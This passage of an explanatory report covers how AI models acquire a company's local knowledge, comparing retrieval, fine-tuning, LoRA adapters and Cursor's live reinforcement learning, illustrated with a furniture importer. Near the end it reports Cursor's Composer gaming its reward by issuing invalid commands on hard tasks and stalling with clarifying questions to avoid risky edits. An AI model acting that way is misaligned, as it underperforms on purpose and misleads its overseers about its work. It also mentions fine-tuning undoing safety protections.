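The researchers tested that last possibility with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 points and the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1, so experience added 6.9 points over repeated tries in the same total time. Part of this gain may come from keeping half-finished work rather than from learning lessons the agent could apply to the next job.

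They also estimate that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored similarly low, about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions were generally improvements, so the trend doesn't simply come from submitting more often. But the estimate depends on 18 tasks and a few leading models, and gains can't keep doubling for long when scores are capped at 100. Better general ability would also raise the gain, even among models with similar first scores.

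The feedback is the main reason to doubt that this speed would carry over to an office. An EdgeBench agent can submit its work to a hidden judge, get a score or a diagnosis, and try again. In the gravitational-wave task, one agent submitted 224 times in 12 hours, with a minimum wait of two minutes between submissions. Only 27 of those submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and it was not penalized for the failures.

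Ruth's firm closes its books once a month, so 224 attempts would take almost 19 years. A wrong stock figure goes into the accounts, where the auditors may find it much later, and the finance director doesn't score drafts out of 100. Programming is closer to EdgeBench because an agent can run tests repeatedly, but the tests don't check whether a maintainer would want the code in a different place.

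The importer could narrow the difference by having a copy redo the month-ends that Ruth has already closed and comparing its figures with hers. The copy could make hundreds of attempts in an evening and would probably discover that she always posts the stock a day late. But it would also learn any mistakes she made, and it couldn't learn about the mezzanine from her books.

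## Training a model on one company's data

If the furniture importer lets a copy of the model practise on month-ends that its accountant, Ruth, has already closed, the company can keep the copy's notes and also change the copy's weights, for its own use alone. What the copy learns through its weights takes up no room in the context window, and it can learn that the importer uses account 7310 for trade fair freight without misleading any other customer.

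Training might also help where a model would never run a search. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that retrieval often fails when a model has learned just enough about a question to answer it confidently and wrongly. An assistant that counts signed agreements as renewals is an example. A model trained on the importer's reports might use "renewed" as the sales staff do, without looking anything up.

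### How training puts knowledge into weights

Continued pretraining uses documents unchanged. The model predicts each next word of the commission policy or a supplier contract, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs, such as an invoice and the account to which Ruth posted it. Reinforcement learning uses tasks, such as a month-end close, and a score that someone has to supply. It doesn't require anyone to write out the right steps.

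Roughly, documents suit facts, prompt-response pairs suit formats and habits, and reinforcement learning suits skills that take many steps. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, showed that a model can learn a habit while learning almost no new facts. They fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. When they updated only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learned the answer format but just 1 percent of the new facts. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately, it learned 94 percent of them. A firm that wanted its house style in the weights and its facts in a searchable store could train only the attention layers.

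Training every weight would leave the developer with a full copy of the model for each customer, so firms often train a small add-on called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a layer's table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), LoRA cuts the number of trainable weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with a small loss of quality. The survey also describes retrieval as the default in companies that need answers about their own documents.

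### Why retrieval won the early comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested models on events after their training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about the United States in late 2023. Mistral 7B, an open model, answered 48 percent correctly with no help and 50 percent after continued pretraining on the articles. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training raised the score to 59 percent. With retrieval and no extra training, the model scored 88 percent.

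Training even made retrieval less effective, since the model trained on paraphrases scored 83 percent when it could also search. Another model, Llama 2 7B, fell from 35 to 22 percent after training on the plain articles. The test favored retrieval, though, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages in the collection that the software searched.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of fine-tuning a model on new facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions. After long training on unfamiliar facts alone, it correctly answered only 56 percent of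 the test questions it had reliably answered before. After equally long training on facts it knew well, it still answered 98 percent correctly.

Stopping training early avoided nearly all the damage, but only because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts. Early stopping therefore does not solve the problem for a firm that wants those facts in the weights.

### Rewriting the documents before training

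A firm's policy may state a rule once, but a model seems to need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) generated that variety from 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then describe how pairs and triples of these were related in it, which produced 455 million tokens. Llama 3 8B had become worse at answering questions about the original texts after training on them, but training on the new text raised its score from 39.5 to 56.2 percent.

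Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model in which documents state links between things and a language model memorizes only the links in its training text. Suppose one of the importer's documents links hotel deposits to renewals and another links renewals to sales commission. Rewriting the documents can add the link between deposits and commission, which neither document states. Accuracy stops rising once the rewritten text includes everything that follows from the documents. On this account, no amount of rewriting would teach a model about the mezzanine, because nothing in the importer's files implies it.

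*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, goes further by letting the model choose how to study. The model proposes study techniques for each document, such as a timeline or a quiz, and then uses them to write training text. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores in both studies, in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on rewritten documents | Untrained, with documents supplied |
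|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books | 39.5 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Obscure Wikipedia facts | 7.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Companies' financial filings | 6.0 | 26.8 | 44.4 |

The Wikipedia test was the only one in which a model trained on the documents did as well as one given them to read. It is also the least like a private firm's case, because the model had probably already been trained on those articles many times. On the financial questions, which often require reasoning with figures, the trained model did far worse than one that was given the filings. Each of the Active Reading models was also trained on about four billion words of generated text.

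When Lin and colleagues mixed in 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model's recall on the original questions dropped substantially. They recovered the lost performance by raising the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary text, a procedure closer to pretraining a model than to adapting one for a customer.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

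Kaplan and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on open models and found the same damage, a loss of about 15 points on facts the models had known. To find the cause, they taught the models invented facts. When the invented places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, the models began to make mistakes about real cities like Milan. When the names were random codes, the models forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

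By that account, training on the importer's invoice numbers should do little harm. Training on the importer's private meaning of "renewed" is more worrying, because the model uses that word in many other contexts. This extrapolates from an experiment that covered only names, but much local knowledge consists of ordinary words with unusual meanings.

Their remedy is a form of self-distillation. They train the model briefly on familiar questions and save a snapshot, then train it on the new facts while penalizing it when its predictions move away from the snapshot's. This cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. In the same test, the model forgot nearly as much with LoRA as with ordinary fine-tuning.

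Another approach changes very few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a small model that had a table of a million memory slots and used only a few of them for each word. For each new fact, they updated the 500 slots used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. After the model had learned 1,000 trivia facts one by one, its score on a separate set of questions had fallen by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent for LoRA and 89 percent for full fine-tuning.

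An independent team, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), had less success with the method in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They rebuilt it on an even smaller model, which they trained on medical exam questions. The model gained 2.5 points and forgot little, while LoRA and full fine-tuning led to larger gains and more forgetting, so some of the method's advantage may come from learning less. A customer also can't apply the method to an ordinary model, which has no such table.

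To teach skills, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the on-policy self-distillation that Patel describes, but with an expert's answer in the context window instead of a long working session. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42 percent of problems alone and all of them when it could see an expert's answer to the same problem. The perfect score mainly shows that the model can follow an example, which is all the method requires. A model trained this way learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, unlike a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

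Ruth's past postings are expert examples of this kind, so the method suits a firm with records and no scoring system. However, the method is not guaranteed to protect against forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work from this year in which self-distillation over successive rounds of training increased forgetting. That agrees with Charlie O'Neill's report that models lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates.

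### From a document to an adapter in one step

All these methods need a training job for each customer. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network to produce the adapter directly. The original model processes a document, and the second network compresses the resulting internal numbers into the tables A and B. They trained the second network on a great many documents, adjusting it until the model with the adapter answered questions much as it would with the document in view. Producing an adapter for a new document then takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a reading test, a model with 2 billion weights reached 82.5 percent of the score it got when it could see the passage.

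The second network learns how to absorb a document by training on many organizations' documents, while the content of any one firm's files stays in that firm's adapter. Pooled data from the fleet would therefore supply a method for learning the facts in the importer's own files. Similarly, the pool in the statistical model determined how much weight a copy gave to a few local examples.

*Internalizer* (2026), by Devine, Ryan and colleagues at the AI company Interval, applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With almost nothing in its context window, the model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9 percent of the time with an adapter and 63.4 percent without one. The testers supplied the correct text up to each point, so an early mistake could not cause later ones. This is an easier test than answering questions, and the remaining errors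 would matter a lot if they fell on payment limits or account numbers. The documents were at most 4,096 tokens long, enough for Ruth's four-page checklist but not for most contracts.

Devine and colleagues describe a more specialized version, LatentSkill, which converts the skill files that agents use into adapters. It did better than an agent with the same files in its context window. *Code2LoRA* (2026) generates an adapter for a whole software project, and one variant updates the adapter as programmers change the code.

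### Training against reading in 2026

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Amazon, compared several of these options on patient records, research papers, stories, earnings reports and IBM support notes. The model, Qwen3-8B, scored 24.9 without the documents, so it could not have been relying on its earlier training. The table gives average scores out of 100 when the software supplied the right document.

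| Where the document is | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the context window | 73.6 |
| Compressed cache | 73.4 |
| Trained cache ("cartridge") | 70.6 |
| LoRA adapter | 64.5 |
| All weights, after full fine-tuning | 59.8 |

A cache holds the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and it can replace the text when the model answers later questions. Both kinds of cache in the table were half the usual size. Neither changes the model's weights, so using them is more like giving the model context than training it.

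Real questions are harder because nobody knows in advance which document holds the answer. When the software retrieved three documents and averaged their LoRA adapters, the score on the support notes fell to 23.5, from 57.4 with one document. On the earnings reports it fell from 34.5 to 4.9. A single adapter trained on all the documents at once did better, with 40.0 and 13.0, but this is the arrangement most like a model trained on a company's files, and it was still far behind a model with the right page in view. Cartridges kept their scores as the number of retrieved documents grew. (Three of the four researchers had earlier developed the training recipe that lets cartridges work together.)

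In this study LoRA did not harm the model's general abilities, which seems to contradict the 71 percent loss in the sparse memory experiment. But the Amazon adapters each held one document and learned to imitate the same model with that document in its context, while the sparse memory experiment trained one adapter on 1,000 separate facts by ordinary fine-tuning. A firm that kept updating a single adapter with every email would be closer to the sparse memory experiment.

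The main reason to train documents into a model's weights may therefore be speed and cost. A model with the patient records in context has to process about 11,000 tokens for the record alone, and an adapter removes that text from every request. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites studies in which putting long texts into the context window was generally more accurate than retrieving passages but cost substantially more.

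The Amazon comparison tests facts but not skills, and both of its models are small. Most of the research in this section has the same limitation. A better model can outperform a well-trained small one. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 given the right article answered 86.1 percent of the questions correctly, while the trained Llama model with retrieval answered 62.6 percent.

### Two private codebases

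Training is better suited to conventions than to facts. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM Research fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to complete code from two private codebases, a database system of 13 million lines and an asset-management system of 1.3 million. They trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, each consisting of some code and the piece that came next. For comparison, they gave the models without fine-tuning the three or five most similar examples from the same data.

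They measured how many single-character edits would turn a suggestion into the code the programmer wanted. Some results for IBM's Granite model on the database code were as follows, counting only the best opening part of each suggestion:

| What the model had to complete | Untrained | With retrieval | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging statements | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Arguments of a function call | 84 | 82 | 42 |
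| Body of an "if" statement | 188 | 194 | 229 |

Logging in this codebase follows an elaborate private pattern, and the fine-tuned model reproduced most of it. The body of an "if" statement depends on what the program is supposed to do at that point, and fine-tuning made those suggestions worse. Across both codebases, fine-tuned Granite did worse than the base model in 5 of 12 categories by this measure. Fine-tuning did better everywhere when the researchers counted the whole suggestion, mainly because the base models kept generating past the end of the needed code, adding thousands of unwanted characters.

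The programmers who tried the tuned model preferred it, and it answered in about a second. But the alternatives it was tested against were weak. The retrieval system did one simple search, and no agent could open files and follow references. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, left out most of the required logging arguments even with the whole preceding file in its context. The tests did not include the strongest current models with a full set of tools.

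Documentation doesn't always teach a model a company's conventions. *RCL* (2026) describes an experiment in which models kept misusing companies' private code libraries even when given exactly the right documentation. Worked examples in the training data may help with this. But Finkler and colleagues found that the model could not reliably predict discretionary choices, such as the severity a log entry should report.

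### A few dozen month-ends

The database code yielded 200,000 training pairs. Ruth's firm has about 36 closed month-ends from her time there. Rewriting them cannot make up for the shortage, because rewriting each one 350 times, the ratio in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would produce 12,600 accounts of the same 36 events.

In the statistical model, the variance between firms is 1 and the noise variance of each month's evidence is 4, so the expected squared error after 36 month-ends is 1/(1 + 36/4), or 0.1. Rewriting the same evidence into 12,600 versions does not reduce this error. A training run that treated the versions as separate evidence would in effect assume an error of about 0.0003, and would therefore give far too much weight to whatever happened to be odd about those three years.

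The firm must also set aside some month-ends to test the model. Finkler and colleagues had to exclude whole files from training because code within a file is so repetitive that a model trained on half of one looked much better than it later proved in use. If the importer sets aside the latest six month-ends, 30 remain for training.

Reinforcement learning could get more out of each month-end, since the copy can attempt it hundreds of times, but each attempt needs a score. A program can check whether the ledger balances or the copy's figures match Ruth's, but it cannot easily check whether the copy was right to query an invoice or to leave the finance director alone on a Friday. A copy that learned only from the checkable parts would get no better at the rest. Self-distillation from Ruth's own work needs no score, though the copy also learns her mistakes.

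### Permissions, deletion and new base models

If the importer trains a model on all its files, including the payroll, everyone who uses the model uses the same weights. Retrieval software can check whether the person asking may see the payroll before it puts a passage in the context window, but there is no equivalent check for information stored in weights. The importer can instruct the model not to discuss salaries, but the model may not follow that instruction if a warehouse assistant words a question cleverly.

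The firm could train one adapter on documents open to all staff and another on the payroll, and load the second only for people with the right access. But the finance director would need both at once, and combining adapters failed in the Amazon experiments. For adapters that a network generates from documents, *Latent Merger* (2026) instead proposes merging the network's compressed summaries before it turns them into weights. Until a method like this works on ordinary office documents, sensitive files are safer in a searchable store.

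Deletion raises a similar difficulty. If a former employee asks the importer to erase her records, it can remove the files from a searchable store the same day. But a model trained on them may still reproduce what they contained, and Rakotonirina and colleagues note that knowledge in weights or caches is harder to inspect or update than a retrieved passage. The sure way to remove the records is to discard the adapter and train a new one without them. The importer must also find and delete any rewritten versions of her records, which would contain the same personal details. Deletion is easier with a customer's adapter than with shared weights, because the importer can discard its adapter without affecting anyone else.

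The importer would have to replace the adapter anyway whenever it moved to a new base model, because the tables A and B correct one particular W and don't work when added to another. Finkler and colleagues found that the same training sometimes gave much worse results on a new version of the same model, even though its size was the same and its design nearly the same. They traced much of the problem to numerical instability, which careful engineering reduced. Developers now release new versions about every three months, so the importer must either retrain often or use an old model.

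Devine and colleagues describe PorTAL, which learns a task once and refits a thin connecting layer for each new base model. In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, it recovered about 98 percent of the improvement from training afresh. Their own system uses a network to turn documents into adapters, and at most about a tenth of that network is specific to one model. The firm can also reuse its training examples and test questions, which are probably the expensive part.

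A new adapter also needs new safety tests. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a comparison of commercial fine-tuning services, cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning can undo the protections that developers train into a model. A firm that changes the weights four times a year has to repeat the tests each time.

### What an adapter for one customer might cost

The cost depends mostly on how many tokens the training uses. This example assumes that the importer has 1.3 million tokens of useful documents and that a provider charges $3 per million tokens for input, output and training. The estimates rise or fall in proportion to that price.

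The recipe in the Amazon study generates 20 questions for each chunk of text. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, that makes 26,000 question-answer pairs. If each pair is 300 tokens long, a model writes about 8 million tokens and reads 26 million, because it reads the relevant chunk before each answer. This costs roughly $100. Training on the pairs 5 to 20 times, as the study did, uses 39 to 156 million tokens and costs $117 to $468. The total is about $220 to $570.

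The heavier methods cost more. Generating Yang and colleagues' 455 million tokens and training on them twice would cost about $4,100 at the same price. Generating four billion words for Active Reading would cost around $16,000 before training.

If the importer's staff ask 100 questions a working day and each question brings in 10,000 tokens of documents, retrieval costs $3 a day, or $750 a year. The cheapest version of training, with four new adapters a year, would cost between $880 and $2,280 and answer factual questions less accurately. A company that asked a hundred times as many questions of the same documents would spend $75,000 a year on retrieval but no more than the importer on training adapters, so a faster model that was slightly less accurate might be a good bargain.

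These sums leave out people's time. If Ruth spends two days checking each new version, the importer loses eight of her working days a year, which probably costs more than the computing.

### Who has measured the results

For several years, commercial services have let customers fine-tune a developer's models on their own examples. According to *FineTuneBench*, most studies of these services before late 2024 tested style changes or text classification, and few tested whether the services could teach facts. A service that reliably teaches a model to write in a firm's format can be worth buying, but its success with format is little evidence that the model will also learn the firm's payment limits.

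The experiments with newer methods mostly come from the people who developed them, and they measure answers to test questions or edits to code, not whether a customer's staff got more done. Programmers in the IBM Research study gave their opinion of the tuned model, but METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from the truth.

The support-desk study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond remains the best outside evidence that training a model on one company's records helps. But the assistant also showed agents the company's technical documents, so the 14 percent productivity gain includes some benefit from supplying written material. Nobody tested the same assistant with the documents but without the training.

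## Products that retrain on many customers' use

Cursor, the code editor that most of METR's developers chose in 2025, retrains its own models on users' reactions. It updates one shared set of weights and sends the result to every user several times a day, whereas an adapter keeps one customer's lessons from reaching the others. Cursor's engineers have published two accounts of how this works, which makes it the best case for studying what pooled retraining improves in practice.

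### Training a completion model on the Tab key

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and, if its confidence is high enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

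0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 60 percent chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.35, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximizes this reward therefore makes no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

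Cursor's model makes its choices with some randomness, and training reinforces the ones that earned a reward. The training calculation is valid only for choices made by the current version, so every update makes the existing data stale. Cursor therefore installs the new version, collects fresh reactions and updates again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It receives 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle, though users' privacy settings keep many of them out of training.

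Other companies reuse older records and give each one a weight to correct for the change of model. The corrections can go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube capped these weights, and that a live metric worsened by 0.5 percent when it loosened the cap.

Cursor's new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative change, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions and reject 70, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49. Most of the benefit is fewer interruptions from bad suggestions.

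Knowing when to show a suggestion seems to be mostly a general skill. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model should show nothing when nobody could know what the user will do next. They also describe an earlier filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, that used 11 features to predict whether the user would accept a suggestion. These included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the characters before the cursor. Such features mean much the same in any codebase.

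The model could in principle also learn local habits, such as which function a certain team always calls next. But if each programmer triggers 1,000 requests a day, a ten-person team supplies one request in 40,000, so its habits have very little influence on the shared weights.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which an agent edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated projects. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can copy a computer fairly well but not the person giving the instructions, who is present in live sessions.

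In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The signal is noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and the lower latency presumably has nothing to do with knowledge of any customer's codebase.

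The reward for kept edits contains local information that automated tests miss, because a programmer may delete an edit that works if it puts a function in the wrong folder or uses a library the team has abandoned. But the update goes into weights that serve every team, and one team's preference about folders may conflict with another's. Training probably preserves only what pleases most teams, such as looking at neighboring files before deciding where new code belongs. That habit would help even at a firm that had never contributed a session, because it is a way of finding local knowledge.

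Neither Cursor post breaks its results down by customer, programming language or repository. Effects this small would be hard to measure for each customer, though easier for each language. If the share of edits that stay rose from 80 to 81.8 percent, a tester would need about 7,300 edits in each group to detect the difference reliably. A team making 100 agent edits a day would need about seven months to fill both groups, and Cursor could release hundreds of versions in that time.

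Cursor could run a better test, because some of its users are willing to contribute their sessions. It could exclude a random half of those users' repositories from training for a month, then compare how much the model improved on each half. If it improved more on the included repositories, the weights would have picked up something local, whereas equal improvement would mean the gain was general skill.

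Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to "specific organizations or types of work". Tailoring to types of work is more promising because training needs large batches. If a cycle needs two billion tokens, a fifty-person firm that generates 20 million a day would take 100 days to supply them, while a few thousand such firms writing similar software could do it within hours.

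Cursor's data has since gone into a broader model. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes a July 2026 model, trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, whose training included trillions of tokens of interactions between developers and agents. Cursor offers it for finance and legal work as well as programming. The training mix changed in several other ways, so readers can't tell from the model's benchmark scores how much the customer data contributed.

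### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems retrain in a similar loop on what people click and buy. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that groups live user actions into sessions, updates the model from them, and sends new weights every 10 minutes to the copies that serve users. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that its developers retrain and redeploy daily.

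These systems keep what is specific to one person in the input, as a history of that person's behavior, and use the shared weights to interpret it. The TransX report is also unusual in breaking down results by length of history. In tests against the models TransX replaced, its gains in conversions were largest among users with long histories, as one would expect if pooling teaches a model how to use local records. But the tests compared whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of daily retraining, and people with long histories may simply buy more. The gains lasted through a separate five-week test, which is consistent with the daily updates, according to the report.

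Sona's developers also had to ensure that each training example showed the model the same history it saw when it made its recommendation, because the example would not be useful otherwise. The same problem would come up in an office. Suppose a copy at the furniture importer approved a payment in February, under the old signature limit. If the training data paired that decision with the new limit, the update would penalize a correct decision. The developer must therefore keep the information the copy had at the time, which at a company means keeping private documents.

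*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that production systems mostly use reinforcement learning for narrow, well-instrumented components, where repeated decisions leave dense logs and feedback comes quickly. Code completion and recommendations fit that description. Ruth, the importer's accountant, closes the books only twelve times a year, which gives a product far fewer examples to learn from.

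### What may enter the pool

When deciding whose data to train on, developers mainly distinguish between individual and company accounts. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may use and store codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets for training, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, found the same rules in force on September 9, 2026. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor trains on none of this data. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. Cursor's *Security* reports that more than half of all users have Privacy Mode on.

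Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists this data as prompts, outputs, code snippets, filenames, repository structures and feedback. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes accounts that organizations provide and the content of private repositories "at rest", meaning code as GitHub stores it. But snippets that Copilot receives during editing are interaction data, so parts of an individual's private project can still be used for training.

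Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* describes a similar division. Users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans have a setting that controls whether their conversations, including those in Claude Code, can be used for training. Commercial products have separate terms. Turning the setting off keeps new conversations out of future training but does not remove old ones from models already trained. Cursor likewise doesn't immediately retrain existing models when a user deletes an account.

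Zed, which makes another code editor, stores a conversation only when the user shares it by rating a response. This protects users well, but ratings probably come mostly from people who are delighted or annoyed, so Zed gets an uneven sample of users' work.

Employers often add their own restrictions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows Copilot on the university's code only through Business or Enterprise licenses, whose data GitHub excludes from training. Staff may use a personal plan on that code only if training is disabled and they have written approval.

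Model suppliers can also limit what is pooled, since a session in an editor often contains output from another developer's model. In August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the company. Cursor (2026) had announced the sale on August 14. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its November deadline for ending access, and that a new agreement in December keeps its models in the editor and strengthens the protections on how others may use OpenAI's outputs. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build the same week.

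### Why the missing records matter

Under these rules, the pool fills with work by students, freelancers, hobbyists and people at firms too small to buy a team plan. If the importer buys a business plan, its copies receive every update but add no data to the pool.

Losing Ruth's ledger entries matters little in itself, because no other firm needs to know that account 7310 holds trade fair freight. The pool also loses examples that pair a company's documents with what its staff did. In the variance model, a fleet trained on thousands of such examples could predict a new firm's practices from its files before the first month-end. People who work alone supply few of these examples, because a freelancer has no finance director to set signature limits and no warehouse manager who reports work as finished before it is.

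Anonymized business data would not fully replace these records. GitHub says it removes identifying details or combines users' data when possible. If a developer removes customers' names, the model may lose the information it needs to distinguish the importer's use of account 7310 from the other customer's. Combining the records leaves an average, which a model trained on pooled data already learns quickly.

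A developer could instead collect only signals with no content, such as how often people at a company reject suggestions. The training method behind Cursor Tab cannot use these counts alone, because it requires the model's inputs and outputs. But counts are enough to compare two finished versions. Companies that keep their code private could therefore still help a developer decide which version to release, and this would favor versions that adapt well to unfamiliar firms.

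Business records might also contain a lot of general skill. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, says that training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in internal tests. A rise among users outside Microsoft would show that one company's data can improve a model for others, but a rise only among Microsoft's staff could mean that the model learned practices specific to Microsoft.

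Companies have some reason to refuse even a well-designed opt-in. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* disclosed that an attacker had copied records of agent sessions that Cursor was allowed to train on. Most dated from 2025, and a small number contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, which the attacker used to reach other systems. Cursor put the exposure at fewer than 0.05 percent of users outside Privacy Mode, and users in Privacy Mode were unaffected. Passwords are an extreme case of local knowledge, and a pool of raw sessions will contain some.

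In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on a separate internal inquiry, which is not evidence that any confidential data reached SpaceX. An earlier SpaceX coding tool, also named Grok Build, had already caused trouble in July. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in one test for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, and the company deleted the customer data. Collecting a firm's entire codebase is evidently easier than getting permission to do so.

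### What goes wrong when users supply the score

GitHub originally trained Copilot's completions for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor a large number of short, simple suggestions. Programmers nearly always accept a closing bracket, for example, but gain almost nothing from it. GitHub now also optimizes for how many accepted characters people keep, and reports a 20 percent increase in that measure. The new measure could reward long-winded code that people don't trim.

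A user's lack of response to a suggestion is hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which rebuilt Cursor's method with open software, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule also records a rejection when the user has only stopped to answer the phone.

Users may also be wrong about what their firm wants. A new programmer will keep an edit that breaks a convention she hasn't heard of, and a colleague may catch it in review two days later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so by then the reward may already have gone into several updates. In this way, the people who know a workplace least could teach the model to ignore its rules. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs and users judge the finished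 result.

A model's own output can also feed back into its training. Sona's developers discard sessions served by experimental models for this reason. They also screen out bots and limit the influence of users with very short histories.

Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

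Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real people want their work done. That is plausible, but Cursor caught the second trick by monitoring its own statistics, and the post mentions no complaints from users. A reward of zero for doing nothing is deliberate and useful in Cursor Tab, but in Composer a similar option with no penalty let the model avoid hard tasks.

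Clarifying questions matter particularly for local knowledge because a copy of the model can often get that knowledge just by asking. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward has to include a penalty for each question, and the penalty is the same for every customer. If it is too low, the agent asks questions instead of working, and if it is too high, pooled retraining could teach every copy to guess, even at firms where asking is the only way to find out.

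## AI agents inside companies: usage data, case reports and surveys

Cursor's accounts describe a product that many companies share. Evidence from inside the companies that use AI agents includes logs of what businesses ask a model to do, engineers' descriptions of agents they built for colleagues, and surveys of executives. Unlike most benchmarks, these sources cover real work on private data, but almost none has a comparison group.

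### How much businesses tell the model

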